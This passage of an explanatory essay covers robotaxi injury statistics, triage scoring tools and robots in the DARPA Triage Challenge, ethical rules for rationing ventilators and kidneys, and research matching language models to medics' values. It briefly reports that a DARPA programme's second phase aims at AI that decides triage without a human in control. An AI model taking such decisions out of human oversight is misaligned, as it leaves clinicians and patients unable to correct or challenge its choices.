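Near misses usually don't appear either. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father says a Waymo nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet (about 4 metres), while Waymo says the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Some dangers lead to recalls before anyone is hurt. A June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis that could drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

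Companies write the first account of their own crashes. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The 30-day report did, and came with a recall of 950 vehicles, but California had already suspended Cruise's permits. The law firm Cruise hired found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at their first meetings with regulators without pointing out the dragging. It did not find that they had intended to mislead regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned put the company in the best possible light.

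### Injuries per mile

Judging how dangerous robotaxis are overall requires a rate and something to compare it with. The latest large comparison, from Waymo itself, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Change from human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | −95% |
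| Any injury | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | −82% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's researchers calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They then raised it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures don't use this adjustment.

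Waymo's analysis of its own cars warrants some suspicion, but the crash reports behind these figures are public, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Some robotaxis are empty when they crash, which must lower the injury count a little. This can't explain much of the drop in injuries, because crashes in which airbags inflated fell just as far, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

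The comparison also doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver, because the human average includes drunk and distracted ones. The figures don't cover freeways or snowy cities, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately. The serious-injury result is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but a few more crashes would noticeably change the percentage.

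Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. A robotaxi can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. It may also brake unexpectedly, and Waymo's published totals don't separate the two explanations.

### Who bears the remaining risk

A large average improvement can leave some people worse off. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would injure 90 adults and 10 children, while robotaxis would injure 5 adults and 12 children. Total injuries would fall by 83%, but children would be in more danger.

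Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring about people outside cars. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and about 13% of Waymo's, so the reduction in injury crashes is at least as large for these groups as for others. But only 7 of Waymo's injury crashes involved pedestrians, far too few to compare children with adults or to show whether the sensors detect people with darker skin less reliably. The reduction also varied by city, with Waymo's injury crash rate 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles.

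Software can also concentrate risk more than human error usually does. Human drivers make different mistakes in different places, but a fault in how Waymo's software handles school buses is present in thousands of cars at once, and it endangers children who take the bus and hardly anyone else. None of the reported violations caused a collision, so the fault doesn't show up in injury statistics.

Koopman writes that after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. Someone who wants to minimise total harm might agree, if the record was better than that of human drivers. But the woman under the car suffered an injury that an attentive driver would not have caused, and a brief wait could have prevented it. A good overall record can justify letting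 robotaxis drive while engineers look for unknown faults, but it is a poor reason to keep driving with a known fault when fixing it would delay other road users by a few minutes.

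## How triage robots and scoring tools set a patient's priority

Suppose a tornado hits an open-air market and leaves a 40-year-old man with a deep cut in his thigh. He can't walk, but he answers when people speak to him. He is taking 24 breaths a minute and his pulse is 118. In the next few hours, a paramedic, a robot and a hospital's software may each rate how urgently he needs help, and their ratings could easily differ.

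The paramedic would probably use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the 1980s. It is a short decision tree that needs no equipment:

1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. If a patient isn't breathing, the paramedic opens the airway. A patient who then starts to breathe is red (immediate), and one who doesn't is black (dead or beyond help).
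3. A patient taking more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
4. A patient with no pulse at the wrist is red. Some versions check instead whether colour returns to a pressed fingernail within two seconds.
5. A patient who can't follow a simple instruction is red. Everyone else is yellow (delayed).

The man with the cut thigh is tagged yellow. The paramedic presses a dressing onto the wound and moves on without counting his pulse, because START only requires checking whether he has one. If he keeps bleeding, the pulse at his wrist will eventually disappear, but his tag will change to red only if somebody comes back to check him.

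The black tag involves the hardest value judgement. On an ordinary day, paramedics would try to revive someone who had just stopped breathing. Under START, they walk past because the same minutes could save several other people. The cutoffs are also abrupt, so a patient at 30 breaths a minute waits while one at 31 doesn't. A deaf patient who can't hear the instruction in step 5 may get an unnecessary red tag. But anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon and check whether a paramedic followed them.

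### From vital signs to a predicted risk

Once the man reaches an emergency department, a nurse using the Emergency Severity Index would probably expect him to need blood tests and intravenous fluids. Those needs would make him level 3, but his pulse of over 100 would make her consider level 2.

A machine-learning tool starts from much the same facts. Its developers collect records of past visits, including each patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and outcome. The software adjusts a formula until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, it calculates a probability, such as a 5% chance of dying or needing intensive care within a day. It then uses cutoffs chosen by people to convert the probability into an acuity level or an alert.

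In their October 2026 review, Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of tools that predict critical illness in adults and found an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874. AUC measures how well a tool ranks patients by risk. If one patient who became critically ill and one who didn't are picked at random, the tool will have given the first a higher risk about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of these pairs are easy to rank because the patient who didn't become critically ill had only a minor problem, such as a sprained wrist.

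In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI-assisted models ranked patients substantially better than the alternative, with AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher. But results varied so much between studies that the AUC in a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92, and only two studies covered children. Few researchers had properly checked their tool at other hospitals or reported its calibration, meaning whether 5% of the patients given a 5% risk become critically ill. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a high AUC doesn't show that a tool improves decisions at the cutoff a hospital would use or improves patients' outcomes.

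Taylor and colleagues' multisite study of AI-informed triage looked at what nurses did with the advice. Accuracy and speed both improved, which matters because a department can easily speed up triage by being careless. Neither finding shows that fewer patients died.

### Where to set the alarm

A tool with an AUC of 0.874 can miss hardly any emergencies or raise hardly any false alarms, but it can't do both. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 visitors are critically ill, and the tool's scores for the ill and the well form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the predicted risks are well calibrated, the cutoff has these effects:

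| Alert above a predicted risk of | Critically ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 226 | 635 |
| 7% | 134 | 1,507 |
| 3% | 66 | 2,931 |
| 1.4% | 26 | 4,750 |

Each step down the table adds more false alarms per extra patient caught than the one before. Lowering the cutoff from 14% to 7% catches 92 more patients, with about nine false alarms for each. Lowering it from 7% to 3% adds about 21 false alarms for each extra patient, and lowering it further to 1.4% adds more than 40. The man with the 5% risk sets off an alert at a cutoff of 3% but not at 7%.

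The formula for when Uber's car should have braked applies here too. A hospital that sets the cutoff at 3% treats one missed emergency as about 32 times as bad as one false alarm. At 14%, the ratio is about six. Every hospital that switches on an alert has chosen a ratio, though I doubt many have discussed it.

A badly calibrated tool undermines the choice of cutoff. If the software doubles every patient's risk estimate, its AUC stays the same because it still ranks patients in the same order. But a hospital that thinks it has set the cutoff at 7% has really set it at 3.5%, and in this example its nurses would face well over 2,500 false alarms instead of about 1,500. After a few weeks, many would probably start ignoring the alerts.

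Who bears the consequences of errors also affects where people set the cutoff. Ashour and El-Banna found that symptom checkers, which patients use at home, generally favour catching illness over avoiding false alarms. This is prudent for the user and costs the company little, since an emergency department elsewhere has to see the people the symptom checker sends.

### Filling in what a robot can't see

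A robot at the market would struggle to follow START, which requires opening airways and feeling for a pulse. In the 2024 round of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest for triage technology, robots had to stay at least 1 metre from every casualty, according to *Challenge Event 1*. They had to work from cameras, radar and microphones.

*ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design in which a four-legged robot walked up to casualties and asked what was wrong. A neural network trained on emergency records from Yale then assigned each casualty a level from 1 to 5 on the scale used in hospitals. It matched the recorded level 74% of the time overall and 99% for level 1.

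The 99% is less impressive than it looks. Only about 0.1% of the usable records, or roughly 270 patients, were level 1, so the researchers generated synthetic patients by blending the records of similar real ones until all five levels were equally common. They seem to have tested the network on the enlarged data too, in which case many test patients closely resembled ones it had trained on. The robot also didn't measure vital signs. The network learned from levels that nurses had assigned, so it would have learned any bias in them.

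*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes drones and robot dogs that carry separate detectors for signs such as severe bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness. A Bayesian network, which maps how likely each sign is given the others, combines what the detectors report and estimates the signs they don't report. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, had no suitable disaster records to train the network on, so they asked experts instead.

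Three specialists in emergency medicine described the links in words, and the engineers converted their descriptions into probabilities. "Almost always", as with severe bleeding after the loss of a leg, became 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate link became 0.4 to 0.6. The specialists then checked the draft for gaps and challenged its assumptions.

The network can also reason backwards. The team set the chance that someone with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. Suppose that 20% of casualties have a head wound and that 20% of those without one also have closed eyes. If a robot sees closed eyes but can't see the head, the probability of a head wound is

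0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.47

That is more than double the starting figure, but "no wound" is still the more likely answer. A medic who gets only that answer won't know that the odds are nearly even.

### When is a guess better than a blank?

Rusiecki and colleagues tested the network on 20 simulated casualties at the 2024 contest. With nine signs to assess for each, there were 180 possible answers:

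| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 25 | 30 | 125 |
| Detectors and network | 96 | 75 | 9 |

Correct assessments rose from 14% to 53% of the total, and the share of cases answered rose from 31% to 95%. Accuracy among the answers given rose only from 46% to 56%. With no gain in accuracy, the network would still have got about 78 right by answering as often as it did, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from answering cases where the detectors had given no answer. The number of wrong answers more than doubled.

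The detectors never gave an answer for head wounds, but the network got 15 of 19 right. It may have inferred these answers from other signs, but if most casualties had no head wound, answering "normal" every time would do about as well. The researchers compared the system with random guessing, which is a weak test. Comparing it with a rule that always gives the most common answer would have shown more clearly what the network contributes.

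Under the 2024 rules, teams lost no points for a wrong answer, so they had every reason to guess. The following year, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams earned 4 points for a correct answer about severe bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong one. Answering raises a team's expected score when the chance of being right is above 2 / (4 + 2), or one in three. The question has only two possible answers, so the likelier one is right at least half the time, and answering is still better than leaving it blank. For wounds and alertness, the reward and penalty were equal, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

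Under this points system, ignoring bonuses for speed, the 2024 answers score 18 with the detectors alone and 84 with the network added, so the network was worth having even with penalties. But it was wrong more than half the time about arm injuries and all three measures of alertness, and leaving those blank would have raised the total to 109. The team could only have known this afterwards, but with a network that reports its own probabilities, it could make a similar choice in advance.

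DARPA's points poorly reflect what happens to a casualty, because it deducted 2 points whether a robot wrongly reported severe bleeding or wrongly reported none. If a tarpaulin covers a casualty's thigh and the robot wrongly reports no severe bleeding, a medic may go to someone else, whereas a blank entry might have prompted her to lift the tarpaulin. If the robot wrongly reports severe bleeding, she loses a minute.

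A robot's guess about a patient is more useful when the medic has no time to check everyone, because she must choose an order anyway and even weak evidence is better than none. The guess is most dangerous when it reassures her. It would help if her screen showed which signs the robot had observed and which it had inferred, with a probability for each. Rusiecki and colleagues also want future systems to show medics how uncertain an assessment is.

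### Three years of staged disasters

The DARPA Triage Challenge became much harder after its first year. In 2024, eleven teams competed on courses modelled on a plane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield (DARPA, 2024). Each course had 9 to 18 casualties, in daylight, and people could steer the robots (Pamplin, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge*). The 2025 courses had 18 to 30 casualties each, some of them walking about, and added darkness and smoke. The 2026 final required autonomous robots and added medics.

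DART, a drone-based system from the research organisation Battelle, came first in both early rounds. Scores in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* show that its lead in 2025 depended on the setting. DART scored 536 at the plane crash, nearly five times as much as the team UAS-DTU, but at the night ambush it scored 192 to UAS-DTU's 278. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a robot for night rescues.

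The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scene as an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, and others were slumped in cars or wandering around asking for help. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs. Its drones first search with ordinary and infrared cameras and mark each person they find on a map (Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*).

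Medics entered five minutes after the machines and could read the robots' reports before they started. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for the combined score:

- 25% for how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties
- 25% for how quickly and accurately they made a first assessment
- 20% for the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they "died"
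- 15% for ranking casualties correctly for evacuation
- 15% for identifying those who should leave on the first vehicles

Teams got another 15 points if their machines worked autonomously for at least 60% of the run. If each measure runs from 0 to 100, that bonus is worth as much as treating an extra 75% of the severely injured in time. DARPA has a reason to reward autonomy, since a medic who is steering a robot isn't treating anyone. But the treatment measure already reflects that benefit, and a team could in principle win because of the bonus while saving fewer people.

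Four separate tests measured the machines' skills without medics. False alarms lowered scores in the tests of finding casualties and rapid assessment. In the detailed assessment of injuries, both missing and wrong answers lowered the score, which again encouraged guessing. DART won three of the four tests, but RoboScout won the test with medics (DARPA). One event can't show why, but it suggests that a hospital or army should test a triage robot with the people who will use it.

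The casualties were actors and manikins, so nobody has yet shown that these robots save lives. Pamplin explains that organisers checked the robots' readings against chest straps that recorded the actors' real heart rates. But an actor playing a man who has lost two litres of blood presumably has a normal pulse, so he can't be used to test a system that infers bleeding from a racing heart.

In a parallel contest, teams used the first few minutes of data from real trauma patients' records to predict who would need a life-saving treatment, such as a blood transfusion. Pamplin reports each team's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of patients in need whom an algorithm identifies and the percentage of other patients whom it correctly rules out. With vital signs alone, five of the nine teams in 2025 exceeded 70% for transfusions and none exceeded 80%. If 10 of 100 casualties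 need blood and an algorithm is right about 75% of the people in each group, it will miss two or three of the ten and flag more than 20 people who don't need blood.

DARPA also wanted algorithms that adjust to available resources, so that a field tent with little blood can use different cutoffs from a city hospital. This conflicts with the Emergency Nurses Association's rule that a triage level must never depend on the number of free beds. Software can meet both requirements if it keeps the risk estimate separate from the cutoff. The man from the market would have a 5% risk in either place, and anyone reviewing his case could see that he waited longer in the tent because supplies were short.

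## Whose values decide who is treated first

Even with perfect estimates of every patient's risk, someone would still have to decide whether the hospital should aim for the most survivors, the most years of life, or help for whoever is in the greatest danger. In an ordinary emergency department, this choice mostly affects how long people wait, but it can determine who lives when a treatment runs short.

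Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who will die without it. A 25-year-old has a 40% chance of surviving on it and would then live another 55 years. A 70-year-old has a 60% chance and would live another 14. A 45-year-old, who arrived first, has a 50% chance and would live another 35. Multiplying each chance by the years gives 22 expected life-years for the 25-year-old, 8.4 for the 70-year-old and 17.5 for the 45-year-old. If the hospital faced the same choice 100 times, these would be the average results:

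| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Survivors | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most survivors | 70-year-old | 60 | 840 |
| Most life-years | 25-year-old | 40 | 2,200 |
| First come, first served | 45-year-old | 50 | 1,750 |
| Lottery | Each, a third of the time | 50 | about 1,600 |

Software could supply all of these estimates, and errors in them can change who is treated first. If the 25-year-old's real chance is 31%, the life-years rule favours the 45-year-old instead. But a better model would only give the hospital a more accurate estimate of what would be lost under each rule.

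### The case for and against each rule

Disaster triage usually aims to save the most people, which means counting a one-year-old and a grandmother equally. This aim also favours people who were healthier to begin with. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that numbers should not decide who is saved. He reasoned that nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses, so if he could save either five strangers or one, he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance. T. M. Scanlon, building on work by Frances Kamm, later replied that this treats the four additional people as if their presence made no difference. Most people seem to agree with Scanlon, and a hospital writing a policy for 100 ventilators would need a strong reason to accept 50 survivors when it could have 60.

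Counting life-years is based on the idea that a 25-year-old loses more by dying than a 70-year-old does. A related idea is that everyone deserves a "fair innings", a chance to reach a reasonable age. John Harris discussed this idea in *The Value of Life* (1985). He also gave the main objection to ranking people by the years they have left, which is that anyone who wants to go on living would lose all the rest of their life, however long that is. Counting life-years also disadvantages people whose poverty or disability shortens their lives.

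A hospital could also take a position in between, such as counting at most 30 future years for anyone. The expected totals would then be 12 years for the 25-year-old, 15 for the 45-year-old and 8.4 for the 70-year-old, so the 45-year-old would get the ventilator. Any cap from 17 to 43 years gives the same result.

Emergency departments normally treat the patient in greatest need first. This works well when everyone will be treated eventually, because the others only have to wait. When there is only one ventilator, following this rule could mean giving it to someone who will almost certainly die anyway. In the example, all three patients would die without the ventilator, so their need is equal if need means the danger of going without it.

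First come, first served spares doctors from ranking people and lets them keep treating patients they have already started treating. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel objected in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009) that it favours people who are well informed and can travel quickly. In an epidemic, it also favours people who fall ill early.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance, is hard to corrupt and needs no predictions, but it ignores differences that nearly everyone thinks are relevant. Weighting the lottery by each patient's chance of survival raises the number of survivors here only from 50 to about 51. Persad and his co-authors concluded that no single principle is enough, and the people who wrote rules for the Covid-19 pandemic mostly combined several.

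### From principles to points

Crisis standards of care are rules for allocating treatment when a disaster or epidemic leaves too little of it for everyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US hospitals and several states adopted versions of a points system by Douglas White, a critical care doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues. A patient gets 1 to 4 points for organ failure, as a rough measure of the chance of leaving hospital alive. Another illness that will probably kill the patient within five years adds 2 points, or 4 if death is likely within a year. The patient with the lowest total is treated first. If patients tie, the younger age group has priority, and a lottery settles any remaining ties.

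The system therefore aims mainly to save the most people, gives some weight to life-years and uses the fair-innings idea only to break ties. Suppose the 70-year-old's 60% chance of survival and the 45-year-old's 50% fall in the same band, so both get 2 points, while the 25-year-old gets 3. All three should live more than five years if they recover, so nobody gets extra points. The 45-year-old wins the tie by being younger, and the 70-year-old's better chance doesn't count because both are in the same band. If the edge of the band had fallen between 50% and 60%, the 70-year-old would have been treated first.

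Grouping patients into broad priority bands makes sense if the score isn't precise enough to reliably separate a 50% risk of death from a 60% risk. The usual score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Doctors developed it to describe how sick intensive care patients are, not to ration ventilators, and it has overestimated Black patients' risk of dying.

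Disability-rights groups objected to several features of these plans, the crudest of which was outright exclusion. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators. The state dropped the plan in April 2020 after complaints to the federal health department's civil rights office.

Adding points for a shortened life expectancy causes a subtler problem. If the 45-year-old had a muscle disease that would probably be fatal in four years, the total would rise from 2 to 4, which would put this patient behind both of the others, even though the chance of surviving the present illness was still 50%. Organ-failure scores can also count a disability as a sign of acute illness. SOFA rates brain function with a coma scale that gives credit for speaking and moving on request, so a fully alert man with cerebral palsy who can't speak may score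 as if he were barely conscious. Some people who use a ventilator at home also feared that a hospital would take it and give it to someone else.

In 2020, states including Tennessee and Utah agreed with the civil rights office to stop considering long-term life expectancy and to adjust scores for existing disabilities. Germany's 2022 triage law also limits the criterion to short-term survival. These rules remove the penalty for a shorter life expectancy, but a disability that lowers someone's chance of surviving the next few weeks still counts against them. Ignoring that chance would sometimes mean giving the ventilator to someone it was unlikely to save. A fair compromise is to require evidence about the individual patient rather than a guess from the diagnosis.

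### Letting the public set the weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public could supply the values. A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

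The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. Age came up most often, but the researchers had used it as an example, which probably increased the number of mentions. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers then described eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every possible pair.

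A statistical model turned the choices into scores, such that the probability of people choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

*p*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with a history of cancer scored 0.24, and one who drank heavily scored 0.10. The 70-year-old with both scored 0.003. So people penalised heavy drinking more than cancer, perhaps because they blamed the drinker. Such blame is a moral judgement, and a doctor who sees alcoholism as an illness might reject it.

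Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the set of that size with the highest total score. In simulations, the unweighted algorithm matched about 62% of patients of each type. With the scores, it matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Nearly all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

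Changing the scores to 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, in the same order, made hardly any difference. The public therefore only has to agree on an order, which is easier than agreeing on weights. For the same reason, a faint preference can hurt the lowest-ranked patients as much as a strong one. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange, where patients, donors and medical staff should have a say.

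People's answers may not be stable enough for a system to copy. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose which patient should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six of the choices. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to switch to simpler reasoning and others to vary at random. A later answer deserves more weight if the person has thought again, but not if they were just tired, and their choices alone can't show which happened.

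Asking a language model instead would hide this uncertainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on Freedman's eight patients. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whereas people weighed one consideration against another. In a similar test that allowed a coin flip, people used it far more often than the models did. Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions improved their predictions of people's choices by up to 19 percentage points and made them flip a coin more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

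### Matching an algorithm to one medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme matches an algorithm to one trusted person instead. It concerns difficult decisions, described in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists. Researchers measure how a medic tends to decide, set the algorithm to the same profile and calculate how closely the two agree. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), programme manager Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to hand such decisions over to the algorithm.

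Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes:

- **Protocol focus:** sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful
- **Fairness:** treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
- **Risk aversion:** preferring a predictable outcome to one that is better on average
- **Continuing care:** staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones
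- **Moral desert:** favouring patients who have behaved better or aren't to blame for their injuries
- **Utilitarianism:** saving the most people, even if that means withholding care from some

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates software for comparing automated decision-making systems. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no instructions about values, a small language model chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, the same model chose the other person, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

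Hu and colleagues also describe each attribute to the model in words, but they correct for the model's existing bias. They ask five times with a "high" description and five times with a "low" one, then subtract each patient's "low" votes from their "high" votes. If the model picks the thief three times out of five under high moral desert and every time under low, the thief gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the other patient gets 2 − 0 = 2. The system therefore treats the other patient, even though the thief won the "high" vote. With this correction, the best model they tested matched the intended answer about 85% of the time, up from about 50%, but another model, Falcon 7B, barely improved.

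Those figures depend on answers labelled by the person who wrote each scenario and checked by at least one colleague. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent errors in the original set, corrected it and expanded it to 200 cases. They found that models were much better at showing an attribute than at suppressing it. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, gave the intended answer 87% of the time when asked to show a high level of an attribute and 47% of the time when asked to show a low level. The low-level score rose to 68% when the researchers made GPT-4o list the relevant facts, weigh them and discard the unimportant ones before choosing. So a system may still consider a patient's blame when a medic wants it ignored.

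Kitware, the contractor behind several of these systems, later stopped letting the language model make the choice. In the newer method, the model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the person's profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers. The method makes the decision and its flaws easier to inspect. Suppose treating the thief scores 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other patient scores 0.9. The system treats the thief if the medic's profile is 0.4 for moral desert, and the other patient if it is 0.6. The switch comes at 0.5 however badly the thief is bleeding, unless the profile also includes medical need or the injuries affect the model's scores.

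The programme's evaluators have tested whether medics want such a system. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a study of 64 military medical staff that covered four newer attributes: favouring patients who weren't to blame, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants worked through triage scenarios and then saw decisions by different AI systems. When they had to delegate to either a system matched to them or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time.

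That figure is exactly the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. It is less impressive as evidence of trust, because participants chose between two AI systems and couldn't keep the decision for themselves. The correlation between how closely a system matched a participant and how highly that person rated their trust in it was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to develop AI that decides without a human in control, although in 2023 Turek expected people to be able to override it.

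### Do ethical instructions improve triage?

Besides matching a model to a medic, a prompt can use moral language to tell the model to follow an ethical theory. In *TRIAGE*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024) tested this on 87 cases from training materials for START, the colour-tag method for disasters, and its version for children. They gave the cases to six models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with a utilitarian instruction, a duty-based one, or no ethical instruction. The ethical instructions mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. The utilitarian one made GPT-4 significantly worse, which is surprising because START is designed to save the most people.

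Kirch and colleagues suggest that dwelling on ethics can impair decisions in an emergency, and they recommend factual prompts. Another explanation is that a moral choice is already built into the START triage rules. A model told never to abandon anyone in need might reasonably answer "immediate" for a black-tag patient, and that answer would count as an error even though the model followed its instructions. The benchmark is therefore useful for measuring how well a model applies an agreed rule, but it can't show whether the rule is right.

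When they made mistakes, the OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly assigned too much care, while the two open models mostly assigned too little. Kirch and colleagues consider too little care the more serious error. That seems right for a single patient, but in a disaster, giving one patient too much care can leave too little for others.

### Does copying an expert justify the choice?

If a decision has no correct answer, a medic's own values may seem as good a guide as any. She would have used them anyway, and a system built to follow them could extend her judgement to casualties she can't reach. This is a reasonable case for matching an algorithm to her values on questions such as how much risk to accept or when to stop searching for more casualties.

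The case for having software copy medics' decisions is much weaker when those decisions rest on moral desert or loyalty to one's own unit. Even when several treatment orders are defensible, others can be wrong. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, and if a medic breaks that rule, that doesn't make it acceptable for software to copy her. She is trained to judge how badly patients are bleeding, not whether they deserve blame. To treat a thief second, she would also have to be sure which of two patients was the thief.

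Her trust in the system does not show that its values are sound, either. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study for In the Moment with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. They too trusted an AI more when its choices matched their own, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. Agreement apparently raises trust whether or not people have relevant training.

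The patients have no say in whose profile the system uses, and in this respect the system resembles the ethical knob for cars. A patient's priority already depends on which medic reaches them, but a copied profile would apply one medic's quirks to everyone the system sorts. Measuring those quirks could still be useful, because a medic who learned that she favours her own unit could correct for it.

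A better justification for a triage rule is the process used to adopt it. Norman Daniels and James Sabin argued in 1997 that when people disagree about the principles for rationing care, whoever sets the limits should publish their reasons, use reasons that those affected can accept as relevant, and allow appeals. This gives people a chance to find bad rules, though it doesn't guarantee a good one. Disability groups could challenge Alabama's plan because the state had put it in writing. Patients would find it much harder to challenge a profile inferred from one medic's answers unless the hospital or army published it.

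## Bias from sensors and training data

Publishing a triage rule lets patients challenge it, but even a fair rule does little for a patient whom the system has measured badly. Similarly, if a car's software doesn't detect a pedestrian, the Munich planner's risk calculation leaves her out, however much weight it gives to pedestrians' safety.

Sometimes the cause of bias is physical, as when a camera captures fewer pixels of a small child than of an adult. In other cases, the training data includes too few examples of a group. These causes are often hard to tell apart, although they need different remedies.

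### Whom the cameras miss

A pedestrian detector is usually a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image. Researchers compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones. For each pair, they divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and normally count the person as found if the result is above 0.5. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find.

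In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors on American street scenes. They sorted the pedestrians who appeared larger in the images into lighter and darker skin tones and measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by 75%, the detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box could give a car the wrong position for a pedestrian, but that is much less dangerous than missing the pedestrian.

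The gap remained when Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people. However, the test images contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and the researchers calculated that confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000.

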